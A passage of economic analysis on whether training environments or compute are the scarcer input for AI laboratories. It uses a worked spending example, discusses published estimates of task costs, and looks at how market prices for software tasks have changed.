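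Even an exact ratio wouldn't show which input is scarcer, because it describes the whole budget and the question is about the next dollar. Take the laboratory with 10 units of environments and 40 of compute, and suppose a unit of environments costs $5 million and a unit of compute costs $25 million. It spends $50 million on environments and $1 billion on compute, so environments are again about 5% of the total. With another $50 million, it could buy either of these:

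| Extra $50 million spent on | Environments | Compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 40 | 16.0 |
| Environments | 20 | 40 | 26.7 |
| Compute | 10 | 42 | 16.2 |

A sensible laboratory would keep buying environments until another dollar spent on them was only as useful as a dollar spent elsewhere. If it stops long before that, it probably can't find more good environments at the going price. Spending on environments would then be low because they are scarce. But it would also be low if the laboratory already had all the environments it could use, so a small share of spending is consistent with both explanations.

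Greenblatt's estimates suggest that money isn't the obstacle. A billion dollars would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, or 100,000 at $10,000. Like Erdil and colleagues, Greenblatt thinks the cost of making a task should roughly match the cost of the compute for training on it, but estimates that compute at only $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task. One reader of Redwood Research's blog, assuming about 10,000 attempts per task, thought this was 10 to 100 times too low. The reader seems to have reached 10,000 by multiplying the number of training steps by the attempts in each step, which would give the attempts at a single task only if the laboratory trained on nothing else.

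Prices are more informative than budget shares, since buyers bid up the price of something they can't get enough of. In January, interviewees described $20,000 for one task as rare. By July, according to 许, high-quality software tasks were selling for five figures. Good tasks may have become scarcer relative to demand, or tasks may have become much bigger, since models can now do work that takes people weeks. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know either the price of tasks of the same size and quality in both months or how many more tasks a laboratory would buy at today's price if someone could supply them.
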